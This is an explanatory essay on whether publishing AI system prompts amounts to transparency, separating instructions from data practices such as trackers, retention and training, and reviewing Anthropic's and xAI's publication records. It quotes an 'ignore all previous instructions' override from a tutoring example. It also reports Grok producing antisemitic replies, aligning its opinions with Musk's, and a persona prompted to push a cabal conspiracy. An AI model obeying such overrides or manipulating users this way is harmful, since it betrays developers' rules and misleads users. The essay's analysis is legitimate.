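# Does publishing an AI model's instructions count as transparency?

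## What are a model's instructions, and what are data practices?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on large language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. Before a user types anything, the model's developer or the company that deploys it supplies some of that text, called the system prompt. The model should follow this prompt for the whole conversation. A system prompt may set a name and a tone, list topics to avoid, or supply facts the model could not otherwise know. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page of its developer documentation, gives as examples information about the company's current products and encouragement to discuss topics factually and objectively.

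Most developers keep their models' instructions confidential, and some instruct their models to refuse when a user asks to see them, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026). Other companies have begun to publish some of their prompts, sometimes under public pressure, and present this as transparency. But transparency can refer either to how a company instructs its product to behave or to the company's data practices: what it collects about users, why, how long it keeps it, who sees it, and whether it trains models on it. Someone who has typed a medical question into a chatbot may well care more about those data practices.

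### One message, two paths

Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots to see where the message went (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026). They chose it because it combines a health matter with an implicit request about the user's location. Once the user presses enter, the message goes to the company's servers, and two largely separate things happen to it.

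On the first path, software combines the user's message with a good deal of other text before sending it to the model. The system prompt usually comes first, and parts of it are template variables, placeholders that the software fills at run time with the date, the user's city or a remembered fact. OpenAI gives an example in the documentation for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. The opening message identifies the model as ChatGPT and gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2024 and the current date as 28 June 2025. Next comes a developer's instruction to always respond in riddles, followed by tool descriptions, which specify what functions the model can call and how to call them. One function gets the user's location, and another gets the weather in a named city. The user's question, about the weather in San Francisco, comes last.

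Anthropic's software similarly joins text using a fixed template, which is shown in Anthropic's *Define tools*. When a developer's program sends the model a request that includes tools, the software builds a longer system prompt around the developer's own. This prompt starts with a line announcing the tools, followed by formatting rules, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt, and the tool configuration. The developer therefore writes only part of the full prompt. Anthropic also recommends describing each tool in at least three or four sentences, so in a product with many tools, the descriptions can easily be longer than the rest of the prompt.

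The deployed prompt, the full text that a model receives in the running product, may differ from the published prompt, the version that a company makes public. For example, Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt for current models, and that version applies in some chats with web search turned off.

Consumer chatbots also add memories and the earlier messages of the current chat to the model's input. Jazlan and colleagues distinguish saved memories, which the user explicitly asked the chatbot to keep, from reference memories, which the provider's software infers from past chats. If a user mentioned last month that she was trying for a baby, the software may insert that fact above today's question without showing it to her.

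The model then writes an answer or a call to a tool, such as a search for nearby pharmacies. In the procedure set out in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, a program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes again. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

On the second path, the company has a copy of the message. Its servers log it and may store the chat so the user can reopen it later. What happens to the copy after that depends on databases, contracts and staff. People may review it, and the company may train later models on it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that researchers looked at both uses when they compared the policies and interfaces of five major chatbots.

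Some of the copying takes place in the user's own browser, through trackers. A tracker is third-party code in a website or app that sends information about the user to another company. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, set out the steps:

1. The user signs up for the chatbot. A tracker's script, which reacts when someone submits a form, sends her email address to the tracker's server.
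2. She asks her question, and the chatbot generates a short title that summarises it.
3. The chatbot writes that title into the web page, typically as the page's own title or as an entry in the sidebar.
4. At some later event on the page the script reads the page again, and sends the title too.

The tracking company can now connect a named person with the subject of her question. The chatbot's operator put the script on the page, so nobody has to break into anything. On a news site, the same script would collect a headline. Bekos and colleagues found that 21 of the 42 platforms they tested sent conversation titles to trackers.

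The system prompt governs the first path. It need not mention the second, because the model does not control most of it. For example, the model does not decide when a server log is deleted or which scripts a web page loads. Suppose two companies run the same model with the same system prompt. One deletes every chat overnight and embeds no trackers, while the other keeps chats for years, trains on them and loads a dozen trackers. Their published prompts would be identical, and a user could not tell the companies apart by their chatbots' answers. A company can also rewrite its prompt to completely change how its chatbot speaks without changing any of its data practices.

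The two paths overlap somewhat. Memory draws on stored chats, so the text on the first path partly depends on storage on the second. A model that calls a tool can also send a user's data elsewhere. OpenAI says its models should minimize side effects, including tool requests that contain sensitive user data. In its example of a tax question, the model should not paste the user's social security number into the address of an unfamiliar website. That instruction governs only the data the model sends, but the number remains in the chat on the company's servers.

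### The order of authority

Instructions on the first path come from several parties, and they can conflict. OpenAI trains its models to settle such conflicts by rank, in what it calls the chain of command. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* the ranks are as follows:

- Root rules come only from the document itself and OpenAI's detailed policies, and no message can override them.
- System instructions also come only from OpenAI, but can vary with the product or with the user's age.
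- Developer instructions come from the companies and individuals who build applications on OpenAI's models.
- User instructions come from the person typing.
- Guidelines are defaults, on tone for example, that context alone can displace.

Search results, other tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. If two instructions have equal rank, the later one takes precedence. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this ranking.

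OpenAI illustrates the ranking with the example of a maths tutor. A developer instructs the model to give a ninth-grade student hints but never the solution. The student, who has to work out the dimensions of a garden, tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The developer outranks the student, even though the student's message is more recent, so a compliant model withholds the answer and asks the student for ideas on turning the description into an equation.

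As Neumann and colleagues note, people sometimes still use "system prompt" for what OpenAI calls a developer message, and the term is useful for covering both layers. Users, who have the least authority, also have the least visibility and may know nothing of the system and developer messages above them. Even developers may not know what OpenAI's system messages contain or that they exist. This is largely why publication looks attractive, since the student in the example has no other good way to learn that the refusal was the developer's choice.

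### Prompt, training and specification

A system prompt is only one way to shape a model's behaviour. Training also shapes it, by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what text it produces. Editing the prompt doesn't change the parameters, so the effects of training remain. Editing is much quicker than retraining, because the next conversation can start from the new text. Neumann and colleagues point to xAI, which added and removed instructions in one of Grok's prompts several times in a single week of July 2025.

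OpenAI's release notes include examples of both kinds of change. In October 2025 the company trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, which it labelled a system prompt update. Both changes would have seemed much the same to a user, because each made the chatbot respond differently. A published prompt could reveal only the second kind of change, so it gives a partial account even of the model's behaviour.

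A model specification, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, fills some of that gap. It is a longer document stating the values and rules that a company tries to train into its model, and it is written mainly for people rather than for the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the text usually describes how the company wants its models to behave now or up to three months ahead, and that the models in its products do not yet fully match it. It also says that the spec "describes the model, not the entire product". The system people use also includes features such as memory, as well as monitoring and policy enforcement.

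So a specification can be very long and still leave out most data practices, though it may mention a few. In a side remark in the *Model Spec*, OpenAI discloses that it monitors automatically for violations of its usage policies and that, after human review, it may refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to law enforcement. This is an important data practice, but OpenAI mentions it to explain why the model itself should not report users, and the remark gives no retention period for the chats that staff review.

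### The questions about data

The usual document for the second path is the privacy policy, a company's public statement of its data practices, which the law requires in many places. A guide from the University of California, San Francisco, UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, sorts OpenAI's documents along this line, with the *Model Spec* under intended behaviour and the privacy policy under data handling, retention and training use. Whatever form it takes, a description of data practices has to answer six questions. For the person who asked about pregnancy tests, they come to this:

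- What does the company collect? The words of the message are the obvious part. Her email address, her location, the title of the chat and anything the memory software has inferred about her may go with them.
- For what purpose? Running the service, catching abuse and selling advertising are different purposes, and she might accept the first two and object to the third.
- How long does the company keep it? Retention, the time before deletion, can differ between the chat, the server logs and any copy that a reviewer has opened.
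- Who receives it? Candidates include the company's own reviewers, the firms behind the trackers, and the authorities. Some services also pass the message to a model that another company runs, as Jazlan and colleagues describe in the case of OpenRouter.
- Does the company train models on it? This needs its own answer because deleting a chat later does not by itself undo the training.
- What choices does she have? Jazlan and colleagues group the usual controls into memory settings, an opt-out from training, and private or temporary chats. Each covers only so much. Opting out of training, for example, need not shorten retention.

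A company could answer all six and keep its system prompt secret. It could also publish the prompt and answer none of them.

### Transparency as a relation

Whether either of those companies counts as transparent depends on details that the word "transparent" doesn't specify. Neumann and colleagues describe the debate in AI governance as one over what information companies should disclose, to whom, and how. The definition should also include purpose, because a document that is more than sufficient for one use can be useless for another. A company is transparent to a given audience about a given matter, for a given purpose, if that audience can use what the company discloses about the matter to achieve the purpose.

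A published system prompt can do well by this definition. The matter is the product's instructions, the audience is anyone who wants to read them, and the purpose might be to find out whether a strange refusal was deliberate. OpenAI similarly argues that publishing its specification helps people tell bugs from intended behavior. But if a user wants to know whether an advertising firm has learned of her question about pregnancy tests, even an accurate, complete and up-to-date prompt will not help her, because it concerns a different matter.

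Transparency also depends on who sees the instructions. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers submit their system prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would check the prompts for manipulation, conflicts of interest and missing safeguards, and the public would learn whether a product had earned a certificate. The prompts would stay confidential, partly to protect the product from attackers. The company would therefore be transparent to auditors about the wording of its instructions, but to users only about the result of the audit. That result might be enough for users to choose between two chatbots, but not to work out why one of them had changed the subject.

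## What is the argument that publishing instructions is transparency?

Companies that publish their prompts tend to mention transparency in a sentence and move on, so a reader has to reconstruct the argument. A fair version goes like this:

1. A company steers its product partly through a system prompt, and the prompt affects the answers people get.
2. The people who get those answers have good reason to want to know what the company told the product to do.
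3. A company is open about something if it shows it to the people who have good reason to want to know.
4. The company publishes the prompt, and the published prompt matches the deployed one.
5. Therefore the company is open about its instructions.
6. The instructions set out how the company intends the product to behave.
7. Therefore the company is open about the product's intended behaviour.
8. A company that is open about its product's intended behaviour is open about the product.
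9. Therefore the company is open about the product as a whole, including what it does with users' data.

Someone can accept line 5 without accepting line 7 or line 9, because each further step needs another premise, and the premises become less plausible. The claim of openness about instructions depends mainly on line 4, a factual premise that may be true of one product and false of another. The claim of openness about intended behaviour also needs line 6, which is at best partly true, because companies train much of the intended behaviour into the model without writing it in the prompt. The claim of openness about the whole product needs line 8, which is false, because two companies can publish identical prompts and handle their users' chats quite differently.

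### Who argues for what

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, argued for openness about instructions in February 2025, after users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), quotes a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected because it thought users should see "what it is we're asking Grok to do". In another post, reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he added that xAI had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should". He was therefore claiming that users are entitled to see the instructions and that outsiders who see them will catch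 mistakes. Both claims concern only instructions. At that point xAI let Grok reveal its prompts but did not issue them as documents.

xAI began publishing the prompts in May 2025, after another unauthorised change. In the statement that IT-Online carried, the company said the public could now review every prompt change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and give feedback. It hoped this would "strengthen your trust in Grok as a truth-seeking AI". Here the argument has moved on a step. Truth-seeking is a property of the product's behaviour, and a list of instructions is only partial evidence for it.

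Anthropic's reasons were more modest. On 26 August 2024 Alex Albert, its head of developer relations, announced on the social network X that the company would log changes to the default prompts in Claude's web and mobile apps. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* said Albert did not explain why. A company statement that Willison (2024) reproduced the same day comes close to explaining the decision. Users wanted more transparency about when changes are made, and some were finding Claude's answers less helpful than usual. Anthropic replied that it had found no widespread problem and had not changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or the software that runs it. A log of prompt changes lets users check another possible cause themselves. According to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, the company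 also said that publication would help developers and the public understand how the models work in practice, which is a claim about the models' behaviour.

The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* makes the most developed case. Written soon after xAI's release by a group of forecasters worried about superintelligence, it argues that companies should be open about how they intend their models to behave. In the forecasters' view, a public prompt prevents only the "quickest and most hackish abuses", and full confidence would also require the model specification. They want companies to publish both and governments to consider requiring it, and they expect that a mandate in any one large market would force companies to be open everywhere. Neumann and colleagues note that some governments already ask AI vendors for system prompts, and Executive Order 14319 addresses prompts in American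 federal purchasing.

None of xAI, Anthropic, the AI Futures Project or the journalists who covered Anthropic's release argues that publishing a prompt makes a company open about data or about its product as a whole. The closest claim comes from the team behind Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, which released the code of its AI chat extension. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) says that everything from the system prompts to the telemetry (the usage data that the software sends back) was now "available in all transparency". The team had also given users' questions about data collection as a reason for the release. But its claim relied on the code, which programmers can read to see what data the extension gathers and sends. They could not learn this from the prompts alone, and even the extension's code doesn't show how long a server keeps the data it receives.

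Some of the praise for Anthropic invites the broad conclusion without stating it. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* opened with the company's claim of "uncompromising integrity" for its models, and presented the release as acting on that claim. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Publishes the 'System Prompts' That Make Claude Tick*, said Anthropic was continuing its effort to paint itself as a more ethical and transparent vendor. Both articles describe the company or its models in general, so a reader could easily assume that the same virtues extend to stored chats. VentureBeat was more careful, reporting that observers saw a new standard of transparency but also that Anthropic kept the source code, the training data and the model's parameters to itself. It described the benefit to users as seeing how their chatbot "is designed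 to act". Anthropic's own documentation is narrower still, and describes the prompt only in terms of information and behaviour. The broad conclusion comes mostly from journalists, although xAI's remark about trust shows that companies can encourage it too.

### What publication makes possible

The prompt is the easiest place to bias a chatbot. One employee can do it with a sentence, whereas training a view into the model takes weeks or months and involves more people. Publishing the prompt exposes this kind of manipulation, and the AI Futures Project expects publication to deter it too, since a company would know that people were reading.

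The forecasters worry more about subtle cases than about crude ones such as Grok bringing up South African politics in reply to unrelated questions. They imagine a later Grok that guides users towards pro-Musk opinions in ways that seem natural, or a chatbot that suggests a particular brand of antidepressant to a sad user. In any single conversation this might pass for ordinary advice, but an instruction to do it would be obvious to anyone who read the prompt.

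This benefit doesn't require many readers. People in the survey by Neumann and colleagues overwhelmingly wanted transparency about prompts, but even if few of them ever open one, a single alert reader can warn the rest. This happened in July 2025, when a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased led users to accuse Grok of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

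Publishing dated prompts also lets readers compare versions. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The new prompt had a long section forbidding the model to reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books, and Willison doubted it was a coincidence that two music publishers had sued Anthropic days earlier. The new prompt also omitted older rules meant to keep users from becoming dependent on Claude, such as not inviting them to continue the conversation. Someone who read only the new prompt could not have noticed that these rules were gone. Willison has since automated the comparison, using a program that checks for changes every day and an OpenAI model that summarises them.

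Comparing published prompts reliably shows that the published wording changed, but it is weaker evidence that the product changed. The instructions for ending an abusive conversation were also deleted from the published prompt, yet Claude could still describe such a procedure when Willison asked, and it attributed the procedure to an unpublished block of text.

Published prompts also help researchers. According to the IDEEAS Lab's *The Hidden Impact of System Prompts in AI Interactions*, someone who studies several chatbots without knowing their instructions cannot properly document the method, explain why the products differ or replicate the findings. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may mistake a behaviour caused by the prompt for a fixed trait of the model. For example, the 2024 Claude prompts told the model to respond as if it were completely face blind and never to identify a person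 from an image. A user who uploaded a photograph might have concluded that Claude couldn't recognise faces. After reading the prompt, Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, wondered whether the same models might be more capable with faces when developers access them directly, without that prompt.

The wording of a prompt does not always reveal its purpose. *What makes Claude Claude?* (Carrigan, 2024) reproduces a March 2024 post in which the Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell shared an early Claude 3 prompt and commented on each part. One instruction told Claude to help with tasks that express widely held views even if it disagreed with them. Askell explained that Claude had been somewhat more likely to refuse tasks involving right-wing views than left-wing ones, and that this line was meant to even that out. As a side effect, it made Claude treat fringe positions as one of two reasonable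 sides, so Anthropic added another line to correct for that. Few readers could have worked this out from the prompt, and Anthropic's later releases mostly consist of the prompt alone.

### Trained values, attackers and marketing

One objection is that the prompt omits whatever the company trained into the model, and the AI Futures Project accepts this. In its description, a company writes the values it wants into a specification, people and AI systems turn that document into thousands of questions and answers, and the model is trained on good and bad answers until it follows the document. A company with a long-term plan to manipulate public opinion could do so at this stage and leave no sign of it in the prompt. The project thinks it would be impractical for companies to publish the whole process or for outsiders to sort through it, so it asks for the specification instead.

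This is a good reply as far as intended behaviour goes, and having both documents makes line 6 of the argument much more plausible. But the model may still not behave as intended. Neumann and colleagues observe that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their prompts do, and training can fail to produce the behaviour a specification describes.

A company could also publish a false prompt or specification. The AI Futures Project answers that companies in every industry have reasons to lie, but most are honest about most things because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish explicit lies more harshly than silence. It also proposes legal protection for whistleblowers, so that an employee who knew of a secret specification could report it and expose the company to a charge of securities fraud. That might well deter fabrication, but it does less to prevent omission,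 because a company that publishes an accurate "core" prompt and withholds the rest has not lied. The Project concedes in a footnote that if the South Africa instruction reached Grok through a peripheral tool, as some people suggested, publishing the prompt would not have revealed it.

Companies usually justify secrecy by citing security and competition. Neumann and colleagues list several legitimate reasons for it, including guarding against prompt injection (text designed to make a model disregard its instructions), protecting proprietary methods, and keeping users from finding ways around the safety rules. The security researchers ITPro interviewed thought publishing prompts posed only a modest danger. Vincenzo Ciancaglini of Trend Micro said a prompt might help with some attacks, but many others don't depend on it and often begin by making the model forget it. Shaked Reiner of CyberArk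 Labs argued that attackers will get hold of prompts anyway, so publication mainly helps ordinary users. Askell had also called it trivial to extract Claude's prompt.

Although instructions are easy to extract, publishing them gives readers an authentic text. A model that recites its instructions may invent some of them, a caveat the AI Futures Project attaches to Grok's own account of the South Africa instruction. An official text also has a date, and people who can't extract prompts can read it. Some passages should probably still stay secret. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a list of especially dangerous bomb-making techniques that the model must not mention. It would let the company black out the list if the company explains why and has independent experts confirm that the hidden part contains nothing else.

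The worry about copying depends on how much a prompt is worth. The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* notes that companies typically treat prompts as trade secrets. The team behind Microsoft's editor, VS Code, took the opposite view in May 2025. When it announced that it would release its code, it explained that models had improved so much that there was less need for "secret sauce" prompting. This is one company's judgement about one kind of product, and a small firm whose whole service is a clever prompt on somebody else's model could reasonably disagree.

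Some also suspect that publication is marketing. The blog Tao of Mac called Anthropic's release "a curious mix of transparency and marketing". Alastair Paterson, who runs a data protection firm, told ITPro that Anthropic seemed to want to look more open than OpenAI and Google, and had probably judged the publicity worth any added risk. Both may be right, but an accurate prompt is just as informative when a company publishes it to win customers, and users gain if competitors feel pressure to follow. The motive matters more for what the company leaves out, because a company that discloses for the sake of its reputation will probably begin with whatever is least likely to harm it. Instructions about tone and song lyrics pose little risk, whereas a plain account of who reads users' chats might do a good deal of damage.

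### The division of labour between prompts and privacy policies

Published prompts include very little about what happens to a user's messages, and some people object to this. The natural reply is that prompts cover behaviour and privacy policies cover data, so neither should be blamed for omitting the other's subject. Companies already divide their documents roughly this way.

There are good reasons to put details about data handling in a privacy policy instead of the prompt. The model processes the prompt in every conversation, so each extra sentence uses computing power and may distract from the rest. A data retention schedule would be mostly wasted there because the model doesn't delete the data. A privacy policy is written for people and regulators, and regulators can hold the company to it. Merging the two would probably make both harder to use. A medicine leaflet lists doses and side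 effects but not what the pharmacy does with prescription records, and people don't generally consider that omission secretive.

The reply is a good defence of the prompt, but it also limits what a company can claim for publishing one. If the division of labour excuses the prompt for omitting retention, then a company that publishes the prompt deserves no credit for transparency about retention, and so can't accept praise for transparency in general. Anyone who relies on this reply has to give up line 9.

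The reply also depends on the other document answering the user's question. Suppose a privacy policy says only that the company may share information with partners for business purposes. The woman who asked about pregnancy tests wants to know whether an advertising firm has learned of her question. The prompt doesn't address this, and the policy is too vague to tell her. The policy is the defective document, but the same company wrote both. The company can reasonably leave a subject out of the prompt if the policy covers it, but it has much less excuse when neither document does.

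Some practices also involve both behaviour and data. The Grok prompt that xAI published in May 2025 included a passage, used when memory was switched on, telling the model that it had access to details of earlier conversations. If a user asked the model to forget something, it was supposed to explain how to do that. Whether the stored chat is deleted after the user follows the explanation depends on xAI's servers, which the privacy policy covers. To find out whether a forgotten fact is gone, the user needs both the prompt and the privacy policy, and needs to know that they describe the same feature.

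Advertising could be an even harder case. The AI Futures Project hopes that public prompts would expose paid recommendations, and they might. But a prompt could contain an instruction to mention a sponsor's product where relevant, followed by a template variable that the software fills with a product chosen for each user. A user who read the prompt would learn that the answers contain advertising, but not which facts about her determined the choice of product. She might learn from the privacy policy that the company uses chats for personalisation, but not that this affects the chatbot's advice. Even if each document were accurate and complete on its own subject, she could read either one without discovering that her question about pregnancy tests last month was shaping today's recommendations.

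Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford give a general account of this kind of failure in *Seeing without knowing*, an article on algorithmic systems. They criticise the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. They advise looking at how a system's code, people and institutions connect, instead of only inside one component, and argue that making one part visible is not the same as holding the whole system accountable. They also object that transparency puts a heavy burden on individuals, who must find and interpret the information. Dividing the information between two documents adds to that burden, because the user must also fit them together.

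None of this is an argument for secrecy. Ananny and Crawford accept that seeing a system's inner workings can provide insight and prompt further investigation, as largely happened when users found the line about Musk and Trump. Their criticism applies to the assumption that seeing the instructions is enough to know the product. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) applies the same criticism to language models. It warns that information about a model can give people a false sense of power if it doesn't help them do what they are trying to do, and that companies can misuse transparency to shift responsibility onto users. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) adds that too much information can make people worse at spotting errors, which is a reason not to put everything in one enormous document.

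The division of labour between published prompts and privacy policies would be easier to defend if companies stated what each document covers. A company could note on its page of published prompts that the page covers only instructions, and link to the privacy policy. In the policy, it could name the features that appear in the prompt, such as memory, web search and advertising, and explain what data each one uses and where that data goes. A user who read about a feature in the prompt could then look up how it handles data.

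## Are the published instructions complete and current?

A company is open about its instructions only if it publishes its prompt and the published prompt matches the deployed one. Most large AI companies publish no prompt for their chatbots. Anthropic and xAI have published theirs, but whether these match the deployed versions is harder to settle, because the answer varies with the product, the features a user has switched on, and the date.

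### Who publishes, and for which products

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, counts a company as fully transparent about system prompts if it releases the exact prompts in use, keeps a version history, and explains the main design decisions. On the evidence the institute had by 3 June 2026, Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their deployed models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud disclosed none.

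Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. He doesn't explain why he left out xAI, but it was possibly because xAI hadn't updated its published prompts for months. xAI keeps them in a GitHub repository, a public folder of files with a record of every change. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited the company with regularly releasing the full text of the prompts across its Grok products. But in September 2026, xAI's own GitHub page dated the last update to that repository to 18 November 2025. (The institute's 2026 index gives December.) Going by the GitHub date, the repository had gone five months without a change when Willison wrote, and almost ten by September. xAI was still active on GitHub, where it updated three other repositories on 10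 September.

The old date matters because xAI has probably changed its prompts in those ten months. According to the Future of Life Institute, the repository holds prompts for Grok 3, for Grok 4 on the web and on X, and for two smaller features on X, plus some text for developers. It does not list a prompt for Grok 4.2, a later model. Lin and colleagues audited a collected copy of that prompt and found two instructions that work against users, after finding none in the prompt for Grok 4. If that copy is accurate, which is not certain, someone who relied on the repository would have missed a change for the worse. As of September 2026, xAI has published its chat prompts but no longer seems to keep the published versions up to date.

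Anthropic's record is better. The Future of Life Institute lists prompts for 13 Claude models, six of them in more than one version. New prompts appear quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and Willison had compared its prompt with the previous one within two days. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page that carries the English prompt, is dated 1 September, one day before Willison wrote about that prompt. The company is less reliable about documenting features. In the summer of 2025 it added two major ones to the Claude apps and documented them only in short Twitter posts, and Willison had to work out for himself what they did.

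The published prompts apply to Claude's website and apps. Willison regrets that they do not cover Claude Cowork or Claude Code. They also do not cover the API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model.

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, almost reverse this ranking. Anthropic keeps the source code of Claude Code closed, while OpenAI and Mistral have released the code of their agents, Codex and Vibe, including the prompts. Willison could therefore quote a rule in the Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 against mentioning goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they are clearly relevant. xAI released the code of its agent, Grok Build, in July 2026, after users discovered that running it in a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's cloud storage. Willison found the main prompt in the code, along with a second one for the helper agents that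 the main agent starts. The second prompt, which anyone can read on GitHub, includes an instruction not to reveal it to the user.

These files are good evidence of what the coding agents receive, because the software reads its instructions from them. They don't cover ChatGPT or Mistral's chatbot, which have far more users and different prompts. OpenAI describes some ChatGPT instructions without publishing the text. When it launched a study mode in July 2025, it said it had written the instructions with teachers, and it named the instructions' general aims, such as managing cognitive load. Willison obtained what is probably the actual text, which includes an order in capitals not to do the user's work for them.

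Some companies release a model's parameters for anyone to download, and whoever runs a downloaded copy writes its prompt. The Future of Life Institute noted this about Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) in mid-2025. But all three also ran their own chatbots without disclosing their prompts.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

xAI's repository grew out of two scandals. In February 2025 users found the line in Grok's prompt about ignoring sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI withdrew it and blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. (The Future of Life Institute dates this to February 2024 in its 2025 assessments, a slip that it corrected in 2026.) Users had no official text to consult at the time. They knew about the line only because Grok would display its instructions on request, which Babuschkin defended as deliberate.

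In May, Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things. According to the Future of Life Institute, it told users that its creators had instructed it to accept this as real and racially motivated. xAI apologised, rolled back the change and again blamed an employee's unauthorised modification. This time it also put its prompts on GitHub and promised to keep them up to date. A repost on a Chinese developer site, *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), dates the release to 16 May and lists prompts for the Grok 3 chat assistant, the DeepSearch research feature and two features on X. Because xAI had already reversed the change, the files showed the repaired prompt, and people still had to rely on xAI's statement and Grok's own account to learn what the unauthorised instruction had been.

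In July, after an update to its prompt, Grok produced a burst of antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". On 10 July Willison looked for the cause in the prompt published in xAI's repository. His best guess was two instructions, one to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and the other not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. Two days later he added a correction. xAI had blamed different instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and that text appeared nowhere in the repository's history.

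Either the deployed prompt contained instructions that xAI had not published, or xAI's explanation was inaccurate. The first seems much more likely, since the company had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing line. In that case, a careful reader who relied on the repository suspected the wrong sentences. Without any published prompt, he would at least have known that he was guessing. It is also uncertain how much of the model's behavior any sentence in the prompt could explain. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the prompt doesn't make other companies' models racist, so xAI must have been laxer about safety in the model itself.

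In the same week, Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, reportedly refused to give an anonymous user its system prompt. When the user asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, it answered yes. This seemed to show that xAI had given up on openness, and Willison contrasted it with Babuschkin's defence of unprotected prompts. He later added two notes that weaken the story considerably. The refusal may have been a bug in the interface. Grok's prompt apparently contains XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets that web pages also use, and the page may have failed to display text that included them. When another user asked for the tags in a different form, a prompt appeared. But Grok 4 Heavy runs web searches, so it could have found the published prompt for the ordinary Grok 4 and repeated that. Willison concluded that nobody outside could tell for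 sure.

On 15 July the repository worked as xAI had promised. The company had found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the topic and aligned its answer with that. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler meme. xAI announced that it had changed the prompts and pointed to the new wording on GitHub. As Willison reported, one new instruction required Grok's answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another barred it from searching the web for its own identity or preferences, and readers could see that xAI later added "even when asked".

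According to xAI, the model's own reasoning led it to look for Musk's opinions, without any instruction to do so. So even a complete copy of the earlier prompt would not have revealed this behaviour. The published fix was useful mainly because it confirmed that xAI considered the behaviour a fault and had tried to correct it.

Willison thought the weak point was that xAI's staff updated the repository by hand, and he urged the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. This would probably have prevented both the gap in July and the long stretch without updates since November. Staff can easily forget to copy a file, especially during a crisis, when outsiders most want to see the current text.

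xAI kept some prompts out of the repository, so automatic updates would not have disclosed them. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported in August 2025 that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for several characters, including a romantic anime girl called Ani, a therapist and a doctor. Another character's instructions were to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. When the Future of Life Institute listed the repository's contents later that year, none of these characters was on the list.

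### Tools, features and unpublished versions

Anthropic's published prompts also have gaps, the best known being the missing tool descriptions. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, wrote that Anthropic publishes "most" of the prompts for its chat models, and used leaked copies for the tool prompts. A year later the Future of Life Institute found that the descriptions were still missing. In April 2026 Willison asked Claude to list its tools, and it named 23, including ones for searching the web, looking up places and weather, searching earlier conversations, running commands, and recommending Anthropic's other apps. He considers the missing descriptions arguably more important than the published text for anyone who wants to make full use of the product.

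Some of the published text makes little sense without the tool descriptions. For example, the prompt for Opus 4.7 requires the model to search for a suitable tool before claiming that it lacks access to the user's location, calendar, files, memory or past conversations. A reader can learn from this that such tools may exist, but the rules on when to open a user's calendar or how far back to search their chats would be in the descriptions.

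The tool descriptions can also be very long. For their audit of 88 AI products, Lin and colleagues compared copies of the same prompt from different public collections of leaked and disclosed prompts. One copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has about 102,000 characters, and another has about 237,000 because it includes the full tool schemas, the formal definitions of each tool and its inputs. If the schemas account for the whole difference, they make up 57 per cent of the longer copy. This suggests that a copy without the schemas can omit more than half of what the model receives. Neither copy is Anthropic's published text, so these numbers don't measure how much Anthropic withholds.

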